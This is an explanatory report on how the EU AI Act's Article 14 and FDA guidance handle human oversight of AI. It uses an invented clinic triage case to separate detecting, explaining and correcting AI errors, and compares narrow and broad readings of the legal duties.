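# Human oversight mandates and the difference between detecting and correcting AI errors

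## Detecting, explaining and correcting an error are different abilities

A human oversight mandate is a legal rule that a person must be able to watch an AI system in use and step in when it goes wrong. The best-known example is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which covers "high-risk" systems, roughly those whose failure could damage people's health, safety or fundamental rights. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has guidance on AI that covers many of the same issues. Stepping in takes several abilities, and a person may have one and lack the rest.

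### An emergency in the routine queue

Patients can text a clinic. An AI tool sorts their messages by urgency, and nurses answer the urgent ones within an hour and the routine ones within two working days. A woman eight months pregnant writes that her head has been pounding since last night and she keeps seeing sparkles, and asks whether she can take Tylenol. A severe headache with disturbed vision late in pregnancy is a warning sign of pre-eclampsia, a blood-pressure disorder that can kill both mother and child. The tool marks the message as routine, as it does most questions about common painkillers.

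The clinic is invented, but *A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI*, a tutorial on testing such tools, reports that health systems are already exploring AI for triage, the sorting of patients by urgency. The error is also plausible. For *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) had physicians review 2,000 messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. The physicians judged that 165 described a hazard. The language model Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 49 of these and GPT-5.5 flagged 53; newer models have since succeeded both. A clinic can make its tool more cautious, but clinicians then have more messages to review. One screen in the study caught about 85% of the hazards, but it sent 729 of every 1,000 messages to a clinician and still missed 12 hazards per 1,000. No tool or combination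 of tools both caught 80% of the hazards and cleared 80% of the harmless messages, the researchers' bar for sorting without a clinician. Someone therefore has to check the tool's sorting, and in the invented clinic a nurse does this.

Suppose that she does not notice. She skims the routine list at the end of the morning, sees a question about Tylenol labelled "routine", and moves on. She could have corrected the error, since one click moves a message to the top of the urgent queue and an obstetrician is on call down the corridor. The missing ability is *detection*, which means noticing that an AI system's output or behaviour is wrong or abnormal. The label may have contributed. Psychologists call the tendency to rely too much on an automated system's output *automation bias*, and a nurse who trusts the sorting has less reason to read the messages at the bottom closely.

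The PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a study of physicians who handled AI-drafted replies to patient messages. Some of the drafts contained factual errors or harmful omissions, and on average the physicians missed two thirds of these faulty drafts. Most physicians left the faults unrevised, but they may have either missed a fault or noticed it and let it pass.

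A different nurse, who spent years on a maternity ward, reads the message and knows at once that "routine" is wrong. She doesn't know why the tool chose it, because the screen shows only a label and a score. She has detected the error but lacks an *explanation*, which means knowing why the system produced an output well enough to judge whether to rely on it. In this case she doesn't need one. She moves the message up and rings the patient, and the error does no harm.

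Explanation starts to matter when the case is less clear. If the woman had mentioned only a headache, the nurse would have had to consider that the tool might have used information she had not seen, perhaps a normal blood-pressure reading from that morning, and that its label might be better than her hunch. Knowing the basis for the label would help her decide whether to override it and where to look for other errors. If the tool gives messages lower priority when they name a painkiller, she should search the rest of the week's routine list for other painkillers.

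A person can also have the explanation and miss the error. The tool might correctly highlight the word "Tylenol" as the main reason for its label. A nurse who saw this would know why the tool produced its output. But she might feel reassured, because most questions about Tylenol are routine, and leave a woman with pre-eclampsia to wait until Thursday.

Now suppose that the nurse sees both the error and the reason for it but cannot act. The clinic has configured the software so that only a supervisor can re-rank messages, and the supervisor is away until the next morning. Clinic rules forbid the nurse to give this kind of advice on her own authority, and the doctor who could give it is in surgery. She lacks *output correction*, the ability to disregard, replace or undo one output, or stop the system, before harm follows. If the patient has a seizure in the night, a supervisor who moves the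 message on Wednesday fixes the queue but does not correct the error in this sense, because the harm has already happened.

Nurses were in a similar position before AI arrived. *The Effects of an Online Patient Portal*, an interview study at a cancer clinic, describes a job the clinic created for a nurse to read, triage and answer patients' messages. Many of the messages raised issues that a nurse is not allowed to settle alone. "We're the ones assigned to address everything that comes in," one nurse complained. An AI tool that sorts the messages does not solve this problem and may add to it, because the nurse is then also responsible for the sorting.

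In the remaining case, the nurse catches Tuesday's message, understands it, and gets the woman to hospital in time. On Thursday another pregnant patient writes about a headache and blurred vision and asks about ibuprofen, and the tool marks her message as routine too. Tuesday's override moved one message in the queue but didn't change the tool, and it won't unless somebody collects such overrides and passes them to people who can act on them. Preventing the error from recurring requires *system correction*, which means changing, withdrawing or retraining the system.

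Even good nurses are still likely to miss some of these errors. Suppose two such messages arrive each month, and the nurse on duty has a 90% chance of catching each one, independently of the others. The chance that the clinic catches all 24 in a year is 0.9 to the power of 24, or about 8%. Output correction has to succeed every time, so if the system keeps making the same mistake, a nurse who is tired or new will eventually miss it.

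A system can also be corrected without correcting the individual case. The company behind the tool might notice a pattern in its logs and retrain the model in the spring, which protects later patients but not Tuesday's. Correcting the system doesn't strictly require an explanation either. A clinic that has learned only that the tool fails on pregnant patients can stop using it for their messages without finding out about the painkillers.

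People can deliberately correct only the errors they notice, but they can have the ability to correct an error without noticing it, and oversight mandates mostly concern abilities. The nurse who noticed nothing had a working override within reach the whole time. An inspector who confirmed that the override worked would have learned that the output could be corrected, but not whether anyone was going to correct it.

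Researchers on oversight make similar distinctions under other names. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor a system and intervene to reduce its risks, and it lists separate preconditions for monitoring and intervention. To monitor well, an overseer must have the relevant information, pick it out and interpret it correctly. To intervene, she needs authority, skill, willingness and an intervention that is feasible in the circumstances. The maternity nurse with the locked queue meets every condition for monitoring but lacks the authority to intervene.

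Gaube and colleagues also distinguish "real-time" oversight, which halts, modifies or overrides single outputs before harm occurs, from "systemic" oversight, which can recalibrate, redesign or retrain the system. These correspond closely to output correction and system correction, though systemic oversight is somewhat wider because it includes changes to the staff, the task or the organisation around the tool. They treat explanation as one of several aids to monitoring, alongside others such as uncertainty estimates and system logs. It is still useful to treat explanation separately, because much of the dispute over oversight mandates is about whether explanation leads to correction, and that dispute is hard to state if explanation is counted as part of monitoring.

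### Who holds which ability under the AI Act

The AI Act assigns duties by role, and the European Commission's *Article 3* text defines the roles. A *provider*, the software company in the case above, builds an AI system or commissions one, and then supplies it to others or starts using it under its own name. A *deployer*, here the clinic, is the organisation that uses the system under its authority. The Act has no single word for the nurse. The Commission's *Article 14* text refers to the "natural persons to whom human oversight is assigned". This report calls them *overseers*, the people whose job is to watch the system in use and to intervene.

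Neither the nurse, the clinic nor the company has all of these abilities. Whether the nurse detects an error depends on her training and attention, and on how many messages the clinic expects her to handle in an hour. The company decides whether the screen shows reasons for a label and whether there is an override. The clinic decides who may use that override, and the nurse with the locked queue was not allowed to. Normally only the company can retrain the tool, although the clinic can always stop using it. A rule that applies to only one of these parties may therefore leave an ability under another's control.

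Before a high-risk system reaches the market, it has to go through a *conformity assessment*, the procedure that shows whether it meets the Act's requirements, including the one on human oversight. At that point the clinic may not have bought the tool or chosen a nurse to watch it. So the assessor has to judge from the design, the instructions and any available tests whether people they will never meet will be able to oversee it.

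Providers can show compliance more easily by following a *harmonised standard*, a European technical standard written at the Commission's request. Once the Official Journal of the European Union cites the standard, the law presumes that a system built to it meets the requirements the standard covers. What the standard counts as oversight therefore matters a great deal. If it required only an override and a page of instructions, a provider could gain the presumption without anyone checking that a nurse can tell when to use the override or has time to read the instructions.

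There is still some time to settle this, because an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the obligations for high-risk systems (Future of Life Institute, *AI Act Documents*). The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, which its research service updated in October 2026, puts the Act's full effect in 2028.

### Why the distinction became pressing in 2026

Basu, Patel and colleagues (March 2026) reported in *Interpretability without actionability* that a simple classifier trained on a language model's internal signals could tell dangerous patient cases from harmless ones almost perfectly. The model's own answers flagged 45% of the dangerous cases, or 73% on a more generous reading. The best method they tried for using such signals to improve the answers corrected 19 of 79 missed cases. They argued that European and American rules assume a method that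 detects errors can also correct them, and that regulators should ask for evidence of both abilities.

The AI Act requires systems to be designed so that overseers can spot anomalies, interpret outputs, and override or stop the system. The FDA approaches oversight as a regulator of medical devices, where clinicians use a product and its manufacturer remains answerable for it. Scholars of "meaningful human control", an idea with roots in the debate over autonomous weapons, want a system's behaviour to respond to human reasons and some person to be in a position to answer for it. Sceptics of oversight mandates doubt that people can do what these rules expect of them, and suspect that overseers mainly serve to take the blame.

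They disagree about whether a person who can detect an error can usually correct it, and whether she has to understand it first. They also disagree about who should have the power to repair a faulty system, given that the overseer rarely does, and about whether anyone can settle these questions before the system is first used on a patient.

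## What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires of overseers

The first of Article 14's five paragraphs requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Paragraph 2 defines the purpose of this oversight as preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Paragraph 3 divides the work between the provider and the deployer, paragraph 4 lists what overseers must be able to do, and paragraph 5 adds a rule for systems that use faces or other bodily features to identify people at a distance. European law had no general requirement for human oversight of AI before this one, as *'Human oversight' in the EU artificial intelligence act* (Enqvist, 2023) noted when the Act was still a proposal.

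The provider has almost all of these duties, although the overseer works for someone else. This allows two quite different readings of how much a provider, such as the company behind the clinic's triage tool, has to achieve.

### The five points of paragraph 4

A non-binding guide from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), sorts the points of paragraph 4 into two groups. It places (a) and (c) under understanding the system, and (b), (d) and (e) under overseers' awareness of their autonomy over the system, meaning that they make the final decision and are responsible for it. The table compares this grouping with the abilities each point involves, using the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026.

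| Point | What the overseer must be able to do | Ability | AESIA's group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4(a) | Understand the system's relevant capacities and limits, and monitor it so as to detect and address anomalies | Detection, with some correction | Understanding |
| 4(b) | Stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on outputs | Detection, indirectly | Autonomy |
| 4(c) | Interpret the output correctly | Explanation, in part | Understanding |
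| 4(d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse an output | Output correction | Autonomy |
| 4(e) | Intervene in the system's operation, or bring it to a safe halt | Output correction | Autonomy |

Point (a) combines two abilities: overseers must be able to monitor the system with a view to "detecting and addressing" anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance. The article does not define "addressing", which could mean ending the problem or only reporting it to somebody who can. On the second reading, the nurse with the locked queue could have addressed the wrong label by reporting it, even while her patient went on waiting. For point (a), AESIA recommends only information about the system's capabilities and limits. A provider who followed that advice would have to provide for "addressing" under other points, presumably (d) and (e).

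Point (a)'s list of what overseers should detect is also narrower than it looks, because a wrong output need not be an anomaly. Suppose the company's documentation states that the tool misses one emergency in five. If a message about Tylenol and a pounding head then lands in the routine queue, that is expected performance, and a nurse watching only for the unexpected would have no reason to react. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) observe that the Act's documentation rules seem to have overseers check a system against the accuracy its provider expects. They add that Article 14 clearly covers more than that, since it also protects fundamental rights. Paragraph 2 supports this reading, because it covers risks that arise even when people use a system as its provider intended.

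Awareness of automation bias, in point (b), may make overseers more likely to detect errors, but it is not itself a means of detection. AESIA has some grounds for grouping it with autonomy, since a person who accepts every output is not really deciding. But point (b) gives overseers no power, so a nurse can understand automation bias and still be unable to move a message.

Point (c) concerns interpreting the output, which requires less than explaining it. A score of 0.8 beside the word "routine" might mean that 80% of messages with that score turned out not to be urgent, or only that the message resembles other routine ones. A nurse who knows which meaning applies can interpret the output correctly without knowing why this message scored 0.8. The point mentions "interpretation tools and methods" only as an example, and only those that are available. Griesel and Matschak (2025), in *Legal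 Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal*, find it unclear whether such tools must match the state of the art. They doubt that legislators meant to accept outdated ones, although the wording might cover an old method that still gives correct results. AESIA takes the more demanding view that the provider must ensure the tools exist. It recommends techniques such as counterfactuals, which could show the nurse that the label would have been "urgent" if the patient had not mentioned Tylenol.

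Point (d) distinguishes several ways of correcting an output, which differ mainly in timing. A clinic that keeps pregnant patients' messages away from the tool has decided not to use it for them. A nurse *disregards* a label when she reads the message and acts on her own judgement, and *overrides* it when she replaces "routine" with "urgent". She *reverses* an output when she undoes something that has already taken effect, such as an automatic reply promising an answer in two days. Point (d) sets no deadline for any of these actions, so reversing the label after a seizure would satisfy its wording, but hardly the aim of paragraph 2, which is to prevent or minimise the risk.

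Under point (e), the overseer must be able to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that halts it in a safe state. Griesel and Matschak give the example of an AI system that monitors a patient's vital signs during surgery, where simply switching it off could be fatal. In the clinic, after a safe halt, every message might go unsorted to a nurse with a warning that nobody has ranked them. If the messages instead piled up in a folder that nobody opened, stopping the tool would leave patients worse off. A recital, in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Act, adds that where appropriate a system should have built-in limits that it cannot override, and should respond to its human operator.

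### Nobody has to check every output, except in biometric identification

A nurse could have every ability listed in paragraph 4 and never open the routine queue. The Commission's 2020 White Paper on AI had listed a stricter rule as one possible measure, under which an output would take effect only after a human had reviewed it. Griesel and Matschak note that the legislators did not adopt this rule, and that the article leaves open whether oversight must happen in real time.

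*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) calls a person a "gate" if the process can't produce a decision without their contribution, and a "switch" if they can change or block a decision that would otherwise go ahead. The nurse in the example is a switch, because messages stay in the routine queue unless she acts. She would be a gate if she had to approve each label.

Paragraphs 1 to 4 of Article 14 are compatible with oversight in which a person can stop the system or reverse its outputs but doesn't approve them beforehand. For most high-risk uses, AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, still recommends that a person approve outputs before they take effect, because a later reversal may not repair the damage to someone's rights. In its example of a smart insulin pump, a doctor validates or adjusts each proposed dose before the patient takes it.

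Paragraph 5 does require human approval before action for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. If each wrongly accepts 10% of false matches, and they err independently, both will accept a given false match only 1% of the time. Their errors probably won't be independent, since both are likely to see the same high confidence score, so the true figure would be between 1% and 10%. The rule guards against false matches but not missed ones, because the two people review only the matches the system reports.

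The two-person rule has a large exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can deprive someone of their liberty. The rule does not apply in these fields when EU or national law treats it as disproportionate.

### The qualifiers, and what changed from the 2021 proposal

Several phrases limit what Article 14 requires. Oversight measures must be "commensurate" with a system's risks, autonomy and context of use, and overseers must have the abilities in paragraph 4 "as appropriate and proportionate". Griesel and Matschak note that the Act explains none of these terms. They expect providers to have little discretion in practice, because Article 14 covers only high-risk systems, so a provider can't easily argue that light oversight is proportionate.

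The phrase "when technically feasible" qualifies only the measures that a provider builds into the system, such as an override button. Paragraph 3 also allows measures that the provider identifies and the deployer carries out, such as a second reader for messages from pregnant patients, either instead of built-in measures or alongside them. A provider that can't build in a safeguard may therefore be able to meet the requirement through measures the deployer carries out, but infeasibility alone does not excuse the provider from paragraph 1.

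Legislators added some of this flexibility during the negotiations, which Griesel and Matschak followed up to the provisional agreement of early 2024. The Commission's 2021 proposal would have required overseers to "fully understand" a system's capacities and limitations. The European Parliament preferred a sufficient understanding, and the final text requires them to "properly understand" the relevant capacities and limitations. No one can fully understand many AI systems, including the people who built them, so the original wording might have been impossible to satisfy. The legislators also added the safe state to the stop button provision, introduced the proportionality language, and clarified that overseers must be natural persons.

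They rejected some of Parliament's other proposals. One would have waived the stop function where human interference would increase the risks or worsen performance. Griesel and Matschak regret the loss of this exception because a person may be slower or less precise than the machine in some medical uses. Another proposal would have required providers to make sure that overseers are specifically aware of automation bias and confirmation bias. Point (b) kept its weaker form and covers only automation bias. The 2026 amendment changed when Article 14 applies but not its wording.

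### What Articles 13, 26 and 86 add

Article 14 relies on other parts of the Act to give overseers information and powers. Article 13, as adopted in 2024, requires providers to make a system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately, and to supply instructions for use. These instructions must cover the system's accuracy, known circumstances that could create risks and, when appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people. A warning that the tool does badly on messages from pregnant patients would belong in the instructions, and it might help the nurse more than an explanation of any single label. The instructions must also describe the oversight measures and any technical aids to interpretation. They must cover the system's capacity to provide information that explains its output, but only "where applicable", so the Act does not guarantee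 the overseer an explanation of each output.

Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. The clinic that locked its queue has a problem under this article however good the software is, because its nurse lacks authority. Griesel and Matschak note that the Act does not settle how many qualified people a deployer needs, or whether it may outsource oversight.

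Leiden University's *Human in the loop* (2026) summarises a new commentary on Article 14 by Melanie Fink, a professor of European law. Fink groups the requirements for effective oversight under the overseer's authority, understanding of the system and working environment. Authority matters most for correction, and understanding matters most for detection and explanation. The working environment affects all three, and the deployer largely controls it.

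Article 86 of the Act gives a right to an explanation to people affected by certain decisions, but not to overseers. It applies when a deployer makes a decision on the basis of certain high-risk systems, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask the deployer to explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Because the right applies after the decision, the explanation comes too late to help an overseer prevent it. A deployer could also answer in full without knowing why the model produced its output. For example, it could accurately describe the system's role by saying, "The tool ranked your message as routine and a nurse did not change the ranking." The right covers most of the systems listed in the Act's Annex III, which include those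 used in hiring, credit and education. It doesn't cover products that are high-risk only because of the product-safety laws listed in Annex I, as many medical devices are.

### The narrow reading

On the narrow reading, a provider complies if it supplies the functions and information that make intervention possible. The deployer and its staff are responsible for whether anyone intervenes and how well.

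The wording of Article 14 supports reading it as a duty to make oversight possible, without making providers answer for the results. Paragraph 1 requires that systems "can be" effectively overseen. Under paragraph 4, the provider must supply the system to the deployer in a way that ensures overseers are "enabled" to do their tasks, and a person can be enabled to do something and still fail to do it. Under paragraph 2, oversight "shall aim" to reduce risks, which doesn't require that it succeed. If the legislators had wanted to make providers answer for results, they could have set a minimum rate of caught errors or required human review of every output. The White Paper had included the review requirement, but the legislators left it out.

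The division of labour supports the same reading. The AI Act borrows its structure from product-safety law, which makes a manufacturer responsible for its product but not for everything customers do with it. The triage company does not hire the clinic's nurses or set their hours, and Article 26 already addresses whom the clinic chooses as overseers and the support they receive. It would be odd to hold the company in breach of Article 14 because a clinic gave one nurse the messages of four nurses.

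Bauer (2026), who heads a compliance firm, describes Article 14 as a capability standard in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, a paper on liability for failed oversight. In his account, the article requires that a human be able to override the system, not that one be present. He does not consider this reassuring, because regulators can see whether a deployer has assigned and trained an overseer, but not whether she could catch an error. He calls assignment and training a poor proxy for that capability.

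### The broad reading

On the broad reading, a system does not meet Article 14 if intervention by its overseers does not actually reduce the risks under the conditions the provider should expect.

This reading rests first on the word "effectively" in paragraph 1, which would be unnecessary if buttons and instructions were enough. Paragraph 4's stated purpose is to implement the paragraphs before it, so a provider might satisfy all five of its points and still miss the standard they serve. Paragraph 2 requires oversight to address the risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. If the triage tool still misses emergencies after all the work on its data and accuracy, and the nurses miss them too, assigning an overseer has not reduced that risk.

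The wording of paragraph 4 also supports the broad reading. Overseers must be enabled to "properly" understand and "duly" monitor the system and "correctly" interpret its output, and a provider cannot enable someone to interpret a score correctly by giving her a manual that most readers misunderstand. Baum and Laux similarly argue that the law requires overseers to be prepared and able to intervene effectively, so placing a person at the right point in the process isn't enough.

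Laux and Ruschemeier develop the argument furthest, for the duty in point (b) to enable awareness of automation bias. They know of no earlier EU law that names a cognitive bias, and they see a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty as a notification requirement. A company could, for example, put a line in the manual or a banner on the screen telling nurses that people tend to over-trust computers. Laux and Ruschemeier reject the possible defence that the Act requires only that awareness be possible, because Article 14 makes effectiveness the legal standard. They argue that the requirement of effective oversight becomes meaningless unless somebody assesses whether the measures raised awareness. If awareness alone does not reduce the bias, they would require measures that do.

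Laux and Ruschemeier concede that the provider controls only some of the causes of automation bias. Psychologists trace it to interface design and the way a system presents information, but also to tiredness, workload, training, task complexity and whether people are held accountable for their decisions. The deployer controls many of these causes, but Article 14(4)(b) binds only the provider, so Laux and Ruschemeier read Article 26(2) as giving deployers a matching duty for the causes within their control. They also want the harmonised standards to refer to current research on how people work with AI, covering all the relevant biases.

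Proving a breach would be hard. One missed message doesn't show automation bias, since the nurse might have missed it without the label, and re-enacting the work as an experiment would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine what the overseers knew about the bias or use time stamps to see how long they spent on each decision. If the time stamps showed that the nurse cleared sixty routine messages in four minutes, that would be fairly strong evidence that she wasn't reading them.

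### Testing the two readings against the text

Suppose the triage company runs a trial before launch. Every nurse in the trial can explain what the score means and use the override without help. With a normal workload, they catch two of every ten emergencies that the tool has marked as routine. The product passes on the narrow reading, because the functions are there and the nurses know how to use them, but it probably fails on the broad reading.

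The narrow reading doesn't fit the text well in this case. Point (a) requires that overseers be able to monitor the system for problems, and competent nurses who miss eight emergencies in ten under normal conditions do not seem able to do so. The company can't blame the clinic either, because the company itself found the problem under the conditions in which it expects people to use the tool. Saying that overseers are "enabled" claims less than saying they are "successful", but it is still a claim about what they can do, so trial results are evidence for or against it.

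The broad reading is hard to defend if it is taken as a guarantee. "Aim", "minimise" and "commensurate" all imply that some errors will get through, and Article 14 sets no rate at which oversight counts as effective. It also doesn't make a provider responsible for a clinic that ignores the instructions and triples the workload. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) shows that effectiveness can be defined without counting results. Under its definition, an effective overseer needs, among other things, self-control, intentions that fit her role, and access to the relevant aspects of the situation. A provider can improve her access to information but has very little influence over her intentions.

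Article 14 is therefore best read as requiring demonstrated ability. People like the expected overseers, working in the conditions that the instructions describe, must be able to do what paragraph 4 lists, well enough to make a difference to the remaining risk. Unlike the narrow reading, this standard requires a provider to find out whether its measures work. But a provider whose tool performs well in fair trials does not breach Article 14 each time a nurse misses a message, as it would under the broad reading in its strongest form.

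A court might go further than this. Laux and Ruschemeier recount the SCHUFA case, in which the EU's Court of Justice had to decide whether a credit score counted as an automated decision under data protection law. The answer depended on whether the lender's decision rested decisively on the score, even if a person at the lender had the power to decide otherwise. The case concerned different legislation with different wording, but it suggests that the Court may give little weight to an unused power to override.

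A practical objection to any reading stronger than the narrow one is that overseers may never be good enough. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, reports that empirical research suggests people do not perform oversight tasks reliably. According to Leiden University's account, Fink thinks humans are not great at double-checking the accuracy of algorithmic outputs. If they are right, some high-risk systems could not meet a demanding standard, and their providers could not lawfully sell them in the EU. Defenders of the broad reading can accept this, since one would expect such a law to keep systems that nobody can oversee off the market. Fink suggests setting clear goals for oversight in advance and matching them to things people do well, such as hearing from the person affected. That may be sensible policy, but points (a) and (c) still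 require that overseers be able to detect problems and interpret outputs.

### What no clause requires

Even on the broad reading, Article 14 does not require the overseer's own decision to be right. Point (d) gives her the ability to override an output, whether or not the output was wrong. If the nurse moves fifty harmless messages to the urgent queue, she has used that ability and delayed the patients who needed an answer within the hour. Paragraph 2 counts against a design that encourages this, since its purpose is to reduce risk overall, but no clause limits how many correct outputs an overseer may wrongly override. Laux and Ruschemeier suspect that the Article singles out automation bias because of a preference for human autonomy, which makes wrongly rejecting the machine's advice more tolerable than wrongly accepting it. They warn that this focus could push providers to design for too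 much correction.

Often there is also no agreed right answer, so an overseer who corrects an error by one standard may introduce an error by another. In an example that Laux and Ruschemeier take from earlier work, a company sells software that selects job candidates for interview. The company considers the results fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's rate. Ten women and ten men apply, and the software picks three women and four men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which fails the company's test. But with such small numbers, selecting one more woman would close the gap, so the overseer may reasonably decide that the selection was fair. EU discrimination law has relied more on context than on statistics, so it would not settle the matter by arithmetic either.

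Article 14 does not require overseers to be able to repair the model. Its closest terms are "addressing" anomalies and "intervening" in the system's operation, and neither naturally covers retraining. A nurse who stops an AI tool has done all that paragraph 4 enables her to do, even if someone restarts it unchanged the next day. Other parts of the Act place duties to repair or withdraw a faulty system mainly on the provider.

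### When Article 14 applies, and who will interpret it

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the amending law adopted on 8 July 2026, set two dates for the obligations to take effect. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives them as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices.

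An Annex III system placed on the market before 2 December 2027 must meet the requirements only if someone substantially modifies it after that date. A private employer that buys hiring software in November 2027 could therefore use it for years without Article 14 applying. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not anyone modifies them.

The Commission published draft guidelines in 2026 on which AI systems count as high-risk. The law firm Arthur Cox describes three documents, one on general principles and one for each annex. Their one point about oversight is that a provider can't take a system out of the high-risk category by putting a person in charge of its outputs, because human oversight is a requirement the Act places on systems already classified as high-risk.

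None of the three drafts explains what makes oversight effective. Article 96 separately directs the Commission to issue guidelines on applying the requirements themselves, including Article 14, but it is unconfirmed whether it has published any. The European standards bodies are also drafting a standard that covers human oversight. A provider that follows it could gain the presumption of conformity before any court has ruled on what "effectively" means.

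## What FDA guidance requires of clinicians and device makers

The FDA has no counterpart to Article 14. Its expectations for human oversight come from several documents that it wrote for other purposes, such as deciding which software counts as a medical device or helping makers design controls that people can use safely.

Acts of Congress and FDA regulations are binding, but FDA guidance is not. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) carries the agency's usual notice that guidance describes its current thinking and that "should" marks a recommendation rather than a requirement. Draft guidance has even less weight, because the FDA may still change it. Device makers still have good reason to follow guidance, because the FDA reviews their products.

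### Software that escapes device regulation

Before anything else, the triage company would need to know whether its tool is a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 took some *clinical decision support* software, which advises health professionals on a patient's care, out of the legal definition of a device. To qualify, the software must meet four criteria, which turn on what its developer intends it to do:

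1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns such as a heart trace.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports health professionals, or gives them recommendations, in preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease or condition.
4. It enables the professional to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that the developer does not intend her to "rely primarily" on any of them when she makes a diagnosis or treatment decision about an individual patient.

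Software that meets all four criteria is not a device, so the FDA does not review it before sale. The criteria require that clinicians have an opportunity to understand the recommendation, but they do not require a test of whether clinicians catch or correct wrong ones.

There is a reasonable case for this when the clinician has something independent to check. The FDA's examples of exempt software include drug-interaction alerts based on approved drug labels. A doctor who doubts an alert can read the label herself. The case is weaker for a model that has learned from millions of past records, because she may have no outside source to check its reasoning against.

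To satisfy the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers state the software's purpose, its intended users and patients, and the inputs it needs. They should also describe in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm, including the data they used and the results of clinical studies. With each output, the software should show relevant facts about the patient and any problems, such as missing data.

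This background information would help a nurse judge how far to trust a model, but it would not show her why the model marked a particular message as routine. The FDA says that seeing how the software applied its logic to the patient will also help clinicians understand a recommendation. This explanation may be the hardest part to supply for a complex model, and the agency is much less specific about it than about the background information.

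The criterion also concerns what the developer intends, so a developer need not show that clinicians read the basis for a recommendation or catch mistakes by reading it. The FDA notes that some developers may need usability testing to find out whether their design meets the criterion. That testing would check only whether clinicians can review the basis, and a clinician can review it carefully and still accept a wrong recommendation.

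The clinic's triage tool would probably fail the fourth criterion, because a label and a score give the nurse almost nothing to review. The Cures Act separately excludes administrative support for a clinic, as two FDA officials, Faruq and Deoras (2026), point out in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*. The company might argue that sorting an inbox falls under that exclusion, but sorting messages by medical urgency looks more like a clinical judgement than office work.

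### What the 2026 revision changed

The FDA issued the revised guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January. It replaced a 2022 version that met with exceptional opposition, according to *FDA reissues controversial CDS final guidance* (McCarty, 2026). The law firm Cooley, in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), calls the updates incremental, but some affect how much depends on the clinician.

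Software that gives a single recommendation still fails the third criterion, because the FDA reads "recommendations" as options rather than one specific answer. But the agency no longer intends to enforce the device requirements against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. For example, a program could recommend one particular antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. The program would still legally be a device, and the FDA could withdraw this policy without a new Act of Congress.

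One argument for the change is that a longer list isn't always safer. If only one drug suits the patient, a rule requiring alternatives would push developers to show unsuitable ones, and a hurried doctor might choose one of them.

However, the software may be wrong that there is only one option. In another of the FDA's examples, a program may offer a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable". Suppose such a program misjudges the alternatives and offers only migraine for the pregnant woman's symptoms. A list with pre-eclampsia in second place would have reminded the doctor to consider it. Without that reminder, she might still find the mistake by reviewing the basis for the diagnosis, but she would more or less have to think of pre-eclampsia herself.

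Faruq and Deoras explain that the FDA also no longer reads the third criterion as excluding software that supports time-critical decisions, but still considers urgency under the fourth criterion. A program that predicts a patient's risk of future heart trouble from factors such as weight, smoking and blood pressure can benefit from the new leniency, unless it predicts the risk for the next 24 hours. Software that raises an alarm about a possible stroke or sepsis also remains a device.

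The agency reasons that a clinician in a hurry is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation, so the point fits naturally under the fourth criterion. The National Law Review objects that the FDA left the old wording about the third criterion in at least one place, and that "time-critical" could cover many health care settings, so developers still risk device regulation. A different objection is that medical urgency is a poor measure of how much time a clinician has. A nurse with two hundred routine messages to clear before lunch can't study the basis for each label either, even though none of the messages is labeled urgent.

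The FDA treats automation bias as a reason to keep some software under device regulation. It distinguishes errors of commission, in which a clinician follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which a clinician fails to act because nothing prompted her. When it judges whether clinicians can review a recommendation independently, it considers the urgency of the decision and the level of automation. Article 14 instead asks providers to enable overseers to stay aware of the bias. The FDA's response is arguably stronger, since awareness may not help much when there is no time to think.

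The right to review the basis for a recommendation works better against errors of commission than errors of omission. A doctor who receives a surprising recommendation can look into it. The nurse who never opens the Tylenol message makes an error of omission, and a good explanation attached to its label won't help her if she doesn't read it.

### The draft guidance on AI-enabled devices

If the triage tool is a device, the FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on devices with at least one AI function is also relevant (the law firm Morrison Foerster, 2025). The guidance was still a draft in October 2026, when *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported that finalising it was one of the agency's top priorities for the next twelve months. An earlier FDA agenda had placed it on the lower-priority "B-list".

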